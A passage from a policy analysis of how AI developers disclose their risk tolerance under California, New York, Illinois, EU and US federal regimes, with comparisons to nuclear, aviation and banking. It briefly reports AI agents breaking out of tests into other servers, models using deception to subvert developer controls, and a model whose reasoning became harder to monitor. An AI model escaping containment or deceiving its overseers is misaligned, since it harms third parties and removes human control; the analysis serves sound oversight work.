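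Readers could compare METR's estimate with Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, because Anthropic had already published it. thezvi quotes a post in which Cotra made this comparison and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. The range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above 2, so others could reasonably disagree with her. If Anthropic had kept the threshold secret as well, readers would have had an estimate of the speed of progress but couldn't have known whether the company had promised to act on it.

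## What laws and the EU code require in public and in confidence

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but none of these laws requires a developer to state how much risk it accepts. A voluntary European code comes closer by requiring companies that sign it to explain to officials why the remaining risk is acceptable, although they can keep much of the explanation from the public.

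### What California requires companies to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades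 its developer's or user's control.

This definition supplies only half of a risk tolerance because it sets a severity but attaches no probability to the word "material." Yearly chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 could both be material, and SB 53 does not specify the chance at which a company must stop.

The framework must cover ten subjects. One is how the company defines its capability thresholds, which it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Another is how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. Judging whether safeguards are adequate requires some view of how much remaining risk is tolerable. But the company only has to describe its approach to the review, and can leave out the level of risk at which it would judge the safeguards inadequate.

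When the company deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could report that its model meaningfully helps novices and that it found its safeguards adequate without revealing how much risk it tolerates.

A company that does put a tolerance in its framework must keep to it. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would therefore learn that the company had loosened its tolerance, though possibly a month after it released a model under the new one. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of the law, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance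 Frameworks* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have these duties, so bad publicity may worry executives more than the fine.

Even a small fine gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague limits. Suppose one company's framework promises a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, and its staff estimate the risk of a new model at 1 in 4,000. If the company releases the model, the Attorney General can point to a broken promise. A rival that promised only "adequate" safeguards could release a model with the same estimated risk and argue that it had complied. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has written a document with state law in mind. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to align with the three states' requirements, on the day the Illinois House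 passed its bill.

SB 53 could also restrain a company that keeps its tolerance secret, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If executives loosened a secret limit after a bad test result and then announced the model was within it, the announcement could be misleading even though it was literally true, because most people would assume the company had set the limit before the test. The company might reply that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under the law.

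The Attorney General would first have to find out about the change. SB 53 helps by protecting certain employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not reports to external evaluators. An engineer who told an evaluator about the loosened limit would need some other protection, such as the written rules on staff interviews suggested in the section on confidential review.

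### What California receives in confidence

A company that uses a new model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report on it. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The case for keeping them confidential is fairly strong, since an unreleased model may be among a company's most valuable secrets. But people outside the company could still be harmed, for example if the model escapes or someone steals it.

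The office's main difficulty is that it receives a summary written by the company but may not receive the company's limit. Without that limit, an official who reads that the risk is "low" can judge the company's tolerance no better than a member of the public reading one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke out of a test and entered another company's servers,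 as several did in 2026, might not meet any of these conditions.

These reports are also exempt from records requests. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, according to AGORA's text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The public will therefore learn something about past harm, but the office has no similar duty to report on the internal-use summaries, which cover possible future harm.

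### What companies may redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

These rules are stricter than the Seoul commitments, which do not require a company to mark what it withholds. It would also be hard for a company to use them to justify withholding a tolerance figure alone, because the figure is of so little use to attackers or rivals. The company might claim the figure as a trade secret, but it would have to explain the commercial value of keeping it from competitors.

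SB 53 puts more pressure on a company that writes its risk tolerance into its framework and redacts it than on one that leaves it out, because only the first has a redaction to justify. METR's tests of Anthropic's redactions likewise did not cover information that was never written down.

The law also does not require anyone outside the company to compare the redacted and unredacted versions. The Attorney General could presumably seek the stored unredacted text in an enforcement case, but the clause on redactions does not require routine inspection. Unless a company invites an evaluator to read the unredacted version, as Anthropic did with METR, readers have only the company's own description of what it removed.

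### How California is carrying out its law

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think this suits AI because the technology changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, while late ones leave people exposed.

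A year after the law passed, much of the system for checking companies still has to be built. The Carnegie report lists basic choices that California must make early in implementation, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort through incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs a stronger evaluation system and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and both organisations have a direct interest in these choices.

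The level of detail required matters a great deal for risk tolerances. If a framework can satisfy the law by naming a capability and promising suitable safeguards, the state can verify little more than whether the company ran some tests and added some safeguards. If the framework must also explain how the company decides that safeguards are adequate, officials can compare that explanation with what the company did. SB 53 could support the more demanding reading, since "adequacy of mitigations" is one of the ten subjects. It is more doubtful that SB 53 could support a demand for a number, because the law refers to thresholds for capabilities and lets each company define its own.

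On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors. One creates a registry with rules on independence, and the other creates a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires developers to get an audit, although an audit may reduce their liability for harm.

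Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require external evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the frameworks they publish under SB 53. He also wanted companies to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model, because the current law sets a high threshold for reporting them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

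The resulting recommendations, published on 16 November, would require developers to meet state standards for safety, security and transparency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their findings without redactions. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies could no longer choose their own.

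None of this is law yet. If legislators adopt it, its effect on risk tolerances will depend on the safety standard. A standard that set a maximum level of risk would give auditors the external limit they now lack. If the standard only required good procedures, each company could still choose its own limit and would need to tell the verifiers what it was.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, its list of subjects for the framework, and its redaction rules. The laws differ mainly in who enforces them and who checks the company.

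| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Limit it must contain | Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
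| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The act requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the required subjects, according to the summary in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The phrase "in detail", which California's law doesn't contain, gives New York officials stronger grounds to reject a framework that says only that safeguards will be "appropriate". However, a detailed account of capability thresholds would still satisfy the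 clause on thresholds.

The more important difference is that New York gave a regulator power to add to the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, and that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could plausibly use this power to make developers state their risk tolerance, publicly or in confidence, without new legislation. The power covers information that would "facilitate safety and transparency", and a tolerance fits that description well, even if a developer might challenge such a rule by arguing that the act is about capability thresholds.

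A research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the New York office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Reviewers who compare frameworks will quickly notice if two companies use the same threshold but very different safeguards. To find out whether the difference reflects the models or the companies' appetite for risk, they would have to ask each company for its risk limit.

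Confidential reporting will be slower than the quarterly schedule suggests. Under current guidance, companies must file their summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a company assesses a model and begins using it internally on 1 January, the state might not read about the risk until 30 April, when the company may already have trained a better model.

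Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's sections on frameworks and transparency, including its duty to follow its own framework. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

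The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read material on company premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar precautions. Such precautions allow lawmakers to grant access to sensitive evidence without making it public.

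The audit report must cover whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations, the quality of its internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the same copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version.

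The act treats the government like any other reader, which is odd because officials can keep secrets. Its drafters evidently foresaw that the state might obtain unredacted audit reports, since the act exempts any it holds from public records requests. But companies have no duty to hand them over. If an auditor found that a company had loosened its risk limit after a test, the company could try to redact the details as a trade secret before officials saw them. California's November recommendations would avoid this problem by sending unredacted findings to regulators.

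TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits for a different reason. It complained that private auditors would have to make highly subjective determinations, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because an auditor who must decide whether a company kept its promise to apply "adequate" safeguards has to use her own idea of what is adequate. But the company could make her task much less subjective by stating its risk tolerance in the framework, along with the baseline and the confidence it requires.

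### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the public or the economy across the Union. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, and the final text appeared in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the severe risks discussed here. Meta declined to sign the code that summer, and xAI signed only this chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show this in some other way.

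The chapter requires each signatory to set criteria for accepting risk. For every systemic risk it identifies, the signatory normally defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must base the tiers on the model's capabilities, and may also use the model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, estimates of risk, or other suitable measures. For risks outside a core list, it can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

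A signatory can therefore comply without giving a probability of harm. It must still explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. It must also justify why using them this way ensures that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, it must take further measures before going ahead.

This requires more of a company than any of the three American laws does. In California, a company could define "meaningful help to a novice" as a threshold and describe the safeguards it applies beyond that point. A signatory to the European code would also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the worked example, it would have to justify stopping at 99.5% of the added risk rather than at 99% or 99.9%. It could make that argument in words, but an official could reasonably ask it to explain what they mean.

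The company must also include a safety margin that reflects the uncertainty in its assessment and in how well its safeguards work. A margin has to be measured from a limit. If a company tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and aims for an estimate of 1 in 20,000, its margin is a factor of two. That might be enough if its estimates are usually accurate to within 50%, but far too small if they can be wrong by a factor of ten. An official who is told only that the company left a margin cannot judge whether it is large enough.

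Signatories give the fullest information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. They must provide their framework within five business days of confirming it and a Model Report, normally by the time they place the model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and justifies the decision to go ahead. Both documents must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

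The public may get much less. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could leave its acceptance criteria out of the summary if it thinks nobody outside the AI Office needs to see them, at least until the AI Office disagrees.

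California makes companies publish their frameworks and gives officials only summaries about internal use, while the EU code gives officials the full documents and the public a summary only in some circumstances. The European arrangement is better for checking evidence, because officials can read test results that would be dangerous to publish. It is worse for informing the public, who are arguably entitled to know how much risk a company has accepted on their behalf. The governments of Kenya and Brazil, for example, don't receive Model Reports under the code, so people there may have to rely on a summary that omits the company's risk limit.

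### The AI Office's powers and the choices it cannot see

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), the AI Office's three main powers are to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, about a hundred times what New York or Illinois could seek for a repeated violation.

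The AI Office could use its power to demand information to obtain a tolerance that a company has kept secret. It may ask for whatever it needs to assess compliance, and a company's internal limit is plainly relevant to whether the company has justified accepting a risk. But if executives never settled on a limit, there would be no document to obtain, and the Office could establish at most that the company accepted the risk without a limit.

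Martino Lena argues that even officials with good access cannot see an important kind of evidence, because companies present value judgements as technical steps. These include judgements about what "safe" means, what would count as a conclusive test, and when to stop testing. Officials can hardly challenge these judgements if they don't recognise them as such. The code requires companies to justify their acceptance criteria but leaves them considerable freedom over what counts as an adequate justification.

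In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, so it was unclear whether it could do them. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks. Martino Lena thinks this is defensible, and OpenAI disclosed it, but OpenAI did not identify it as a judgement about whether overestimating or underestimating the model's abilities is worse.

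How a company counts refusals can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model faces 100 dangerous tasks, solves 20, fails 50 and refuses 30. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes and 20% if they count as failures. If the threshold for stronger safeguards is 40%, only the first method triggers them. A company with a strict threshold that counts refusals as failures may accept more risk than one with a looser threshold that counts them as successes, as OpenAI does.

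Another example is closer to a risk tolerance. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but deployed the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment as a safeguard. The company said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability, which limits how much of this one safeguard it is willing to give up. Better science could help measure the loss, but could not determine how much loss is acceptable.

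As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle at which companies have to make such judgements. Companies would record their decision at each point and the principles behind it. The Office could compare these decisions and question a company that kept choosing differently from the rest, but it would not tell companies what to decide.

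The proposal would make omissions much easier to spot. If the list asked "how much remaining risk did you accept, and why?", a company could no longer comply by discussing only its capability thresholds. But it could still answer "a low level", and two companies might mean different things by "low". For this entry, at least, the Office would have to specify the form of the answer as well as the question. Companies could still choose their own figures, so regulators would not have to set fixed safety standards, which Martino Lena considers too optimistic to expect when the technology moves so fast.

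Hungary has suggested expanding access by placing EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams might learn how executives reached a decision, including reasons left out of a Model Report. They would still benefit from having the company's limit in writing, for the same reason that METR's embedded staff would.

### A federal review with secret criteria

In the regimes described so far, a company holds the information and the law determines who else may see it. Under a US federal programme, the government also holds secret information of its own. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which instructed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework for reviewing AI models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to thirty days. Participation is voluntary because an executive order cannot make it mandatory without a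 law behind it.

The White House then said it would keep the framework secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that up to early August the process had operated without published criteria or defined timelines. The order lets the NSA's director decide which models it covers. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to stop publishing reports on the models it assesses.

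De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government has good reason to examine models with advanced hacking abilities before release, but objects to a review in which outsiders can't tell what the government is looking for. During the summer, an export control order made Anthropic's frontier models unavailable for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only gradually over two weeks. About 100 organisations received approved access, but the government did not publish the criteria for choosing them.

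Secrecy has some advantages when a government agency runs a test that it lacks when a company tests itself. A regulator may want to hide a test's details from firms with a motive to game it, as the dispute over bank stress tests showed. Publishing the NSA's test questions may also reveal what the agency knows about weaknesses in American networks.

But these reasons apply to the test questions, not to the categories of ability that trigger a review or the level of risk the government will tolerate. De Mooy points out that export controls have long made this distinction. Officials published the encryption key length or hardware performance that brought a product under the rules, but kept their assessment methods classified. They could do the same for AI by publishing the abilities that trigger a review and keeping the test secret. De Mooy also wants a fixed maximum period, release by default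 when it expires, written reasons for any restriction, and annual statistics on the number, length and outcomes of reviews.

Pre-release review could, in principle, produce a better estimate of risk than a company can make alone, because the government knows more about attackers. In the worked example, the NSA might know that there are 40 would-be attackers, not the 20 the company assumed. The company's safeguards would then leave twice as much risk as it thought, and it would need to remove 99.75% of the added risk to stay within its tolerance. The government could tell the company this privately, but without knowing the tolerance, it would not know whether the correction affected the company's decision.

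The public would learn little from a favourable result under the federal framework, because it would see neither the standard nor the evidence. A company could announce that its model had completed the federal review, and customers might take this as a sign of safety, even though the model could have been held to a strict limit, a lax one or none at all. When METR agrees that a risk is low, readers can examine at least some of its reasoning.

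### Bills before Congress

Congress could replace this voluntary process with legal duties. De Mooy discusses two bills that would change disclosure in different ways. Both are proposals, so their terms may change.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. Like the state laws, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Because the threshold is public, developers can tell before training whether the law will apply, which they cannot do under the executive order. De Mooy warns that computing power is a poor measure of danger, since developers can make a model more capable after training with relatively little additional computing. The audits would face the same difficulty as those in Illinois unless the bill also set a risk tolerance or required companies to state their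 own.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would send information to a smaller audience. After receiving a report of a serious incident, the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees. Legislators could then ask the company how likely it had thought such an incident was, and what likelihood would have led it not to release the model. If the company had recorded its tolerance before the release, legislators could check its answer against that record.

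## What to publish, share in confidence or keep internal

Current laws mostly let AI developers decide whom to tell how much risk they accept. In nuclear power, aviation and banking, where there has been more time to work out who should know what, regulators publish the limits, but much of the evidence that companies meet them is not public.

### How other industries divide the information

American nuclear regulators once licensed reactors without stating how much risk they were accepting. Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 but did not define it, and until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk from the most common type of reactor. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the commission's expert advisory committee recommended numerical goals in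 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The committee acknowledged that risk was hard to quantify and that engineers would often have to rely on judgement, but it thought numbers would provide a useful yardstick.

The NRC adopted its goals in 1986 after a trial period and had not changed the policy by 2025. Under the policy, an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths. If someone's yearly chance of dying in an accident is 1 in 2,000, a nearby reactor should add at most 1 in 2 million. The policy is not a regulation, but it influences decisions such as whether to make a plant's owner pay for a safety improvement.

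The NRC also has a simpler goal that the estimated chance of damage to a reactor's core should average no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. The tolerance in the first section's worked example is the same number, but the two limits are not equivalent, because core damage may hurt nobody if the containment building holds. A large early release of radioactive material is closer to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and the NRC's guideline for that is 1 in 100,000 a year.

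These goals are public, but the NRC keeps details of plant security confidential. Plant owners calculate the risks, and NRC staff assess the calculations. The NRC's response to stricter industry targets may reassure AI developers who fear that regulators will turn a strict voluntary limit into law. By 1990, reactor designers were aiming for a core-damage risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the NRC's goal. The commission applauded them but declined to make their target a requirement.

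The limit for airliners is a much smaller number, but it covers a single hour. Koessler and colleagues cite a 1988 document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. According to European certification guidance, regulators reached this figure by aiming to keep the total for all such failures below one in 10 million per hour, assuming that an aircraft could have about a hundred kinds of them, and dividing the total equally.

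Even with limits this low, airlines would have five such accidents a year if they flew 50 million hours and every kind of failure happened as often as its limit allowed. Similarly, an AI developer could make a large total risk look negligible by stating its limit per conversation.

Aircraft manufacturers supply the evidence that a design meets the limit, and the FAA reviews it, delegating some of the work to the manufacturers' own employees. The public sees little of this evidence. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly if a new flight-control function activated in error, without adequately considering how many alarms they would face at once. The limit had been public for decades, but pilots and outside engineers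 had not seen this assumption, so they could not challenge it.

Regulators publish how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. For large American banks, the minimum is 4.5% of their assets, weighted by risk, plus buffers that the Federal Reserve announces for each bank. Examiners also rate each bank's condition and management. The bank's directors see the ratings, but the bank may not publish them.

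The main reason for this secrecy is that publishing a bad rating could itself cause the bank to fail, because depositors might rush to withdraw their money. AI companies don't have an equivalent problem, because the risk falls if customers stop using a model they learn is unsafe. Secrecy also has drawbacks in banking. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Depositors learned this seven weeks after the failure, from the Federal Reserve's own review.

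| | Nuclear power | Airliners | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | NRC | FAA | Bank regulators |
| What the public sees | Safety goals and radiation limits | Maximum probability of catastrophic failures | Capital requirements and banks' reported capital |
| Who sees the confidential evidence | Plant owners and the NRC | Manufacturers and the FAA | Bank directors and supervisors |
| Main difference from AI | The goals protect people near a plant and leave out sabotage | Engineers have long records of how parts fail | A bad rating can cause a run |

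The nuclear goals would be far too lax for AI, because a reactor mainly endangers people nearby, while an AI model can endanger everyone. If a developer could add a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million to each of 340 million Americans, it would cause 170 expected deaths a year, whereas the developer in the worked example tolerates 0.1. A limit for AI therefore has to cover the total harm to society as well as the risk to each person.

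Attackers are a further difficulty. The NRC's advisory committee thought it would be hard to show with great confidence that the chance of a large fuel melt was much below 1 in 10,000, partly because of sabotage, and the 1986 policy left sabotage out. An AI developer can't leave out deliberate misuse, because it is one of the main dangers the developer has to limit. These differences affect which limit to choose and how well anyone can verify it, but they are not a reason to keep the limit secret.

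### What four proposals for AI would disclose

Writers on AI have discussed who should see the evidence much more than who should see the limit. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biological safety tests sort information by how much harm it could do if it spread. Under these tiers, the public in the worked example would learn that the developer ran a controlled trial, how much biology the participants knew, the trial's limitations, and a general risk level before and after safeguards. Trusted contacts, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also receive the full threat model and a detailed interpretation of the results. Information about an unfixed flaw in the filters would go only to those who need to know, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security agencies.

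The Forum lets researchers decide how widely to share a result based on what they find. If a model has a dangerous ability, they may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level. This protects the public from attackers, but people outside the trusted group may learn less about the most dangerous models than about safer ones.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want companies to publish much more of their reasoning. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard they developed in consultation with 23 experts, lists 28 criteria for public reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models. They want companies to report what each test measures, how many questions it contains, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how well humans do on the same test. They also want a company to state its conclusion about risk, what results would have changed it, how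 long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company gives it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which makes a statement for the public report. The tiers don't include this step, so trusted contacts may see the evidence without telling the public whether it supports the company's conclusion.

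The two approaches differ on how publicly companies should explain the step from a test score to a judgement about risk. The Forum would share the details only among trusted contacts, whereas McCaslin and colleagues want companies to explain publicly how much each test contributed to the conclusion. They also want companies to publish a detailed account of the techniques used to get the best performance from a model. The Forum would share most of that only among trusted contacts, though it concedes that many experts favour publishing it.

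STREAM seems the better default for reasoning, since a company can usually explain why a score worried it without publishing a dangerous answer. Several developers already share much of this information with national AI safety institutes and other outside bodies, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM.

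But a company could satisfy all 28 criteria and still release an extremely dangerous model, because McCaslin and colleagues grade the quality of the reporting, not the level of risk. They give the invented example of a developer that raises a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One is that the model increases novices' success in a trial by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. Readers could check these conditions against the results but would not learn why the developer accepts the risk from a model that falls just short of them.

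An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), proposed that developers share information with governments, other developers and independent experts, but not the public. Developers would tell governments about their models, including upcoming training runs. Other developers and experts would receive risk assessments, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details of how companies train their models. Only developers that contributed information would receive any, giving each a reason to take part. To protect their reputations, companies could report embarrassing facts anonymously to other developers and experts, but governments would know which company was involved.

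The proposal is now mainly of historical interest. It relied partly on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and developers now publish much of what Kolt and colleagues wanted them to share privately. It would also have given competitors more information about one another's weaknesses than the Forum would. In their cybersecurity example, participating developers receive the results of one another's penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. One idea that still deserves attention is that companies should report when their internal procedures have failed or were never adopted. A company that ignored its own limit would have had to tell the government, its rivals and independent experts.

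Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, uses materiality as the main criterion for what companies should disclose. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decisions. The draft advises companies to omit anything immaterial, because long reports can make important information hard to find. This conflicts with STREAM, which requires a complete account of the tests in a single document. Both rules make sense for their intended readers, since a researcher may need the full account to repeat a test, while an investor needs to decide whether to buy shares.

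Partnership on AI is the only one of the four to mention risk tolerance, and it does so once, as something that may affect how a company ranks its risks. It also asks what thresholds trigger board attention, executive intervention or public disclosure, which a company could answer by publishing its tolerance. But its draft defines "risks" as threats to the company's own prospects and covers harm to the public under "impacts", so a company could discuss its tolerance for financial loss without saying how many deaths it would risk.

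A company's tolerance for public harm could easily be material, because it helps investors judge when the company might delay a product and helps insurers judge how much liability it is prepared to take on. These readers are becoming more important as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* gives those preparations as one reason for better disclosure. A citizen deciding whether to campaign for a stricter law would also want to know the tolerance.

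In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) observe that test scores are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is a client of Allison-Hope. Investors and policymakers can use a yearly chance of a defined harm much more easily than a score on a biology test. Allison-Hope and Wallace also call for standard formats and a regular schedule, so readers can compare companies and follow changes. For risk tolerances, that would mean every company using the same period and saying whether its figure covers one model or all its models.

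| Proposal | Public information | Restricted information | Closest item to a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | General methods, main findings and limitations | Full threat models and detailed interpretation for trusted contacts; specific weaknesses for those who need them | A general risk level such as "medium" or "high" |
| Kolt and colleagues | None | Training plans for governments; risks, incidents and safeguards also for participating developers and experts | A description of internal risk management |
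| McCaslin and colleagues | Test methods, scores, conclusions and disagreements | Dangerous details for an independent third party, which makes a public statement | The results that would have changed the conclusion |
| Partnership on AI | Material information about governance, strategy, risks and targets | Not covered | Tolerance as a factor in ranking risks; thresholds for action by the board |

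None of the four would clearly require the developer in the worked example to publish its limit of 1 in 10,000. Suppose its safeguards achieve only half the 200-fold reduction it needs, leaving a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. Under the Forum's tiers, the public might read that the risk after safeguards is "low". Trusted contacts could calculate the 1 in 5,000 but would have no limit to compare it with, and neither would the governments in Kolt's scheme. Readers of a STREAM report would see the trial results and the developer's conclusion that its safeguards were good enough. If the developer published its limit and its estimate of the remaining risk, anyone could see that the risk was twice the limit.

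### Who should receive each item

The division below makes the limit public and restricts the dangerous evidence, as the other industries do. The idea of public statements by third parties comes from STREAM, and the figures come from the worked example.

| Item | Publish | Share in confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack killing 1,000 people, with the baseline, the models covered and the confidence required | Nothing further | The figure does not help attackers, and the people at risk can object to it |
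| Its rationale | The benefits and costs considered, and comparisons with other industries | Revenue forecasts and release plans, with the board and auditors | The choice is a value judgement that outsiders can assess without commercial details |
| The risk estimate | The remaining risk and its range | The full calculation, with evaluators and the government | Readers can compare the estimate with the limit, and officials can correct the number of attackers |
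| The threat model | The type of attacker and the kind of harm | Each step of the attack, with the government and a few specialists | Naming the hardest step could help someone overcome it |
| Test results | Scores, methods, number of attempts and human results | Dangerous questions and answers, with an evaluator who makes a public statement | Other scientists can find mistakes without seeing hazardous material |
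| Safeguard details | The types of safeguard, the 200-fold reduction needed and the reduction achieved | How the filters work and any unfixed flaws, with evaluators and people who can fix them | The totals show whether protection is sufficient, while the details could help someone evade it |
| Dissenting views | The subject of the disagreement, how many people disagreed and how the company resolved it | The full arguments, with the board and evaluators | Readers learn that the conclusion was contested, and staff can still speak frankly |
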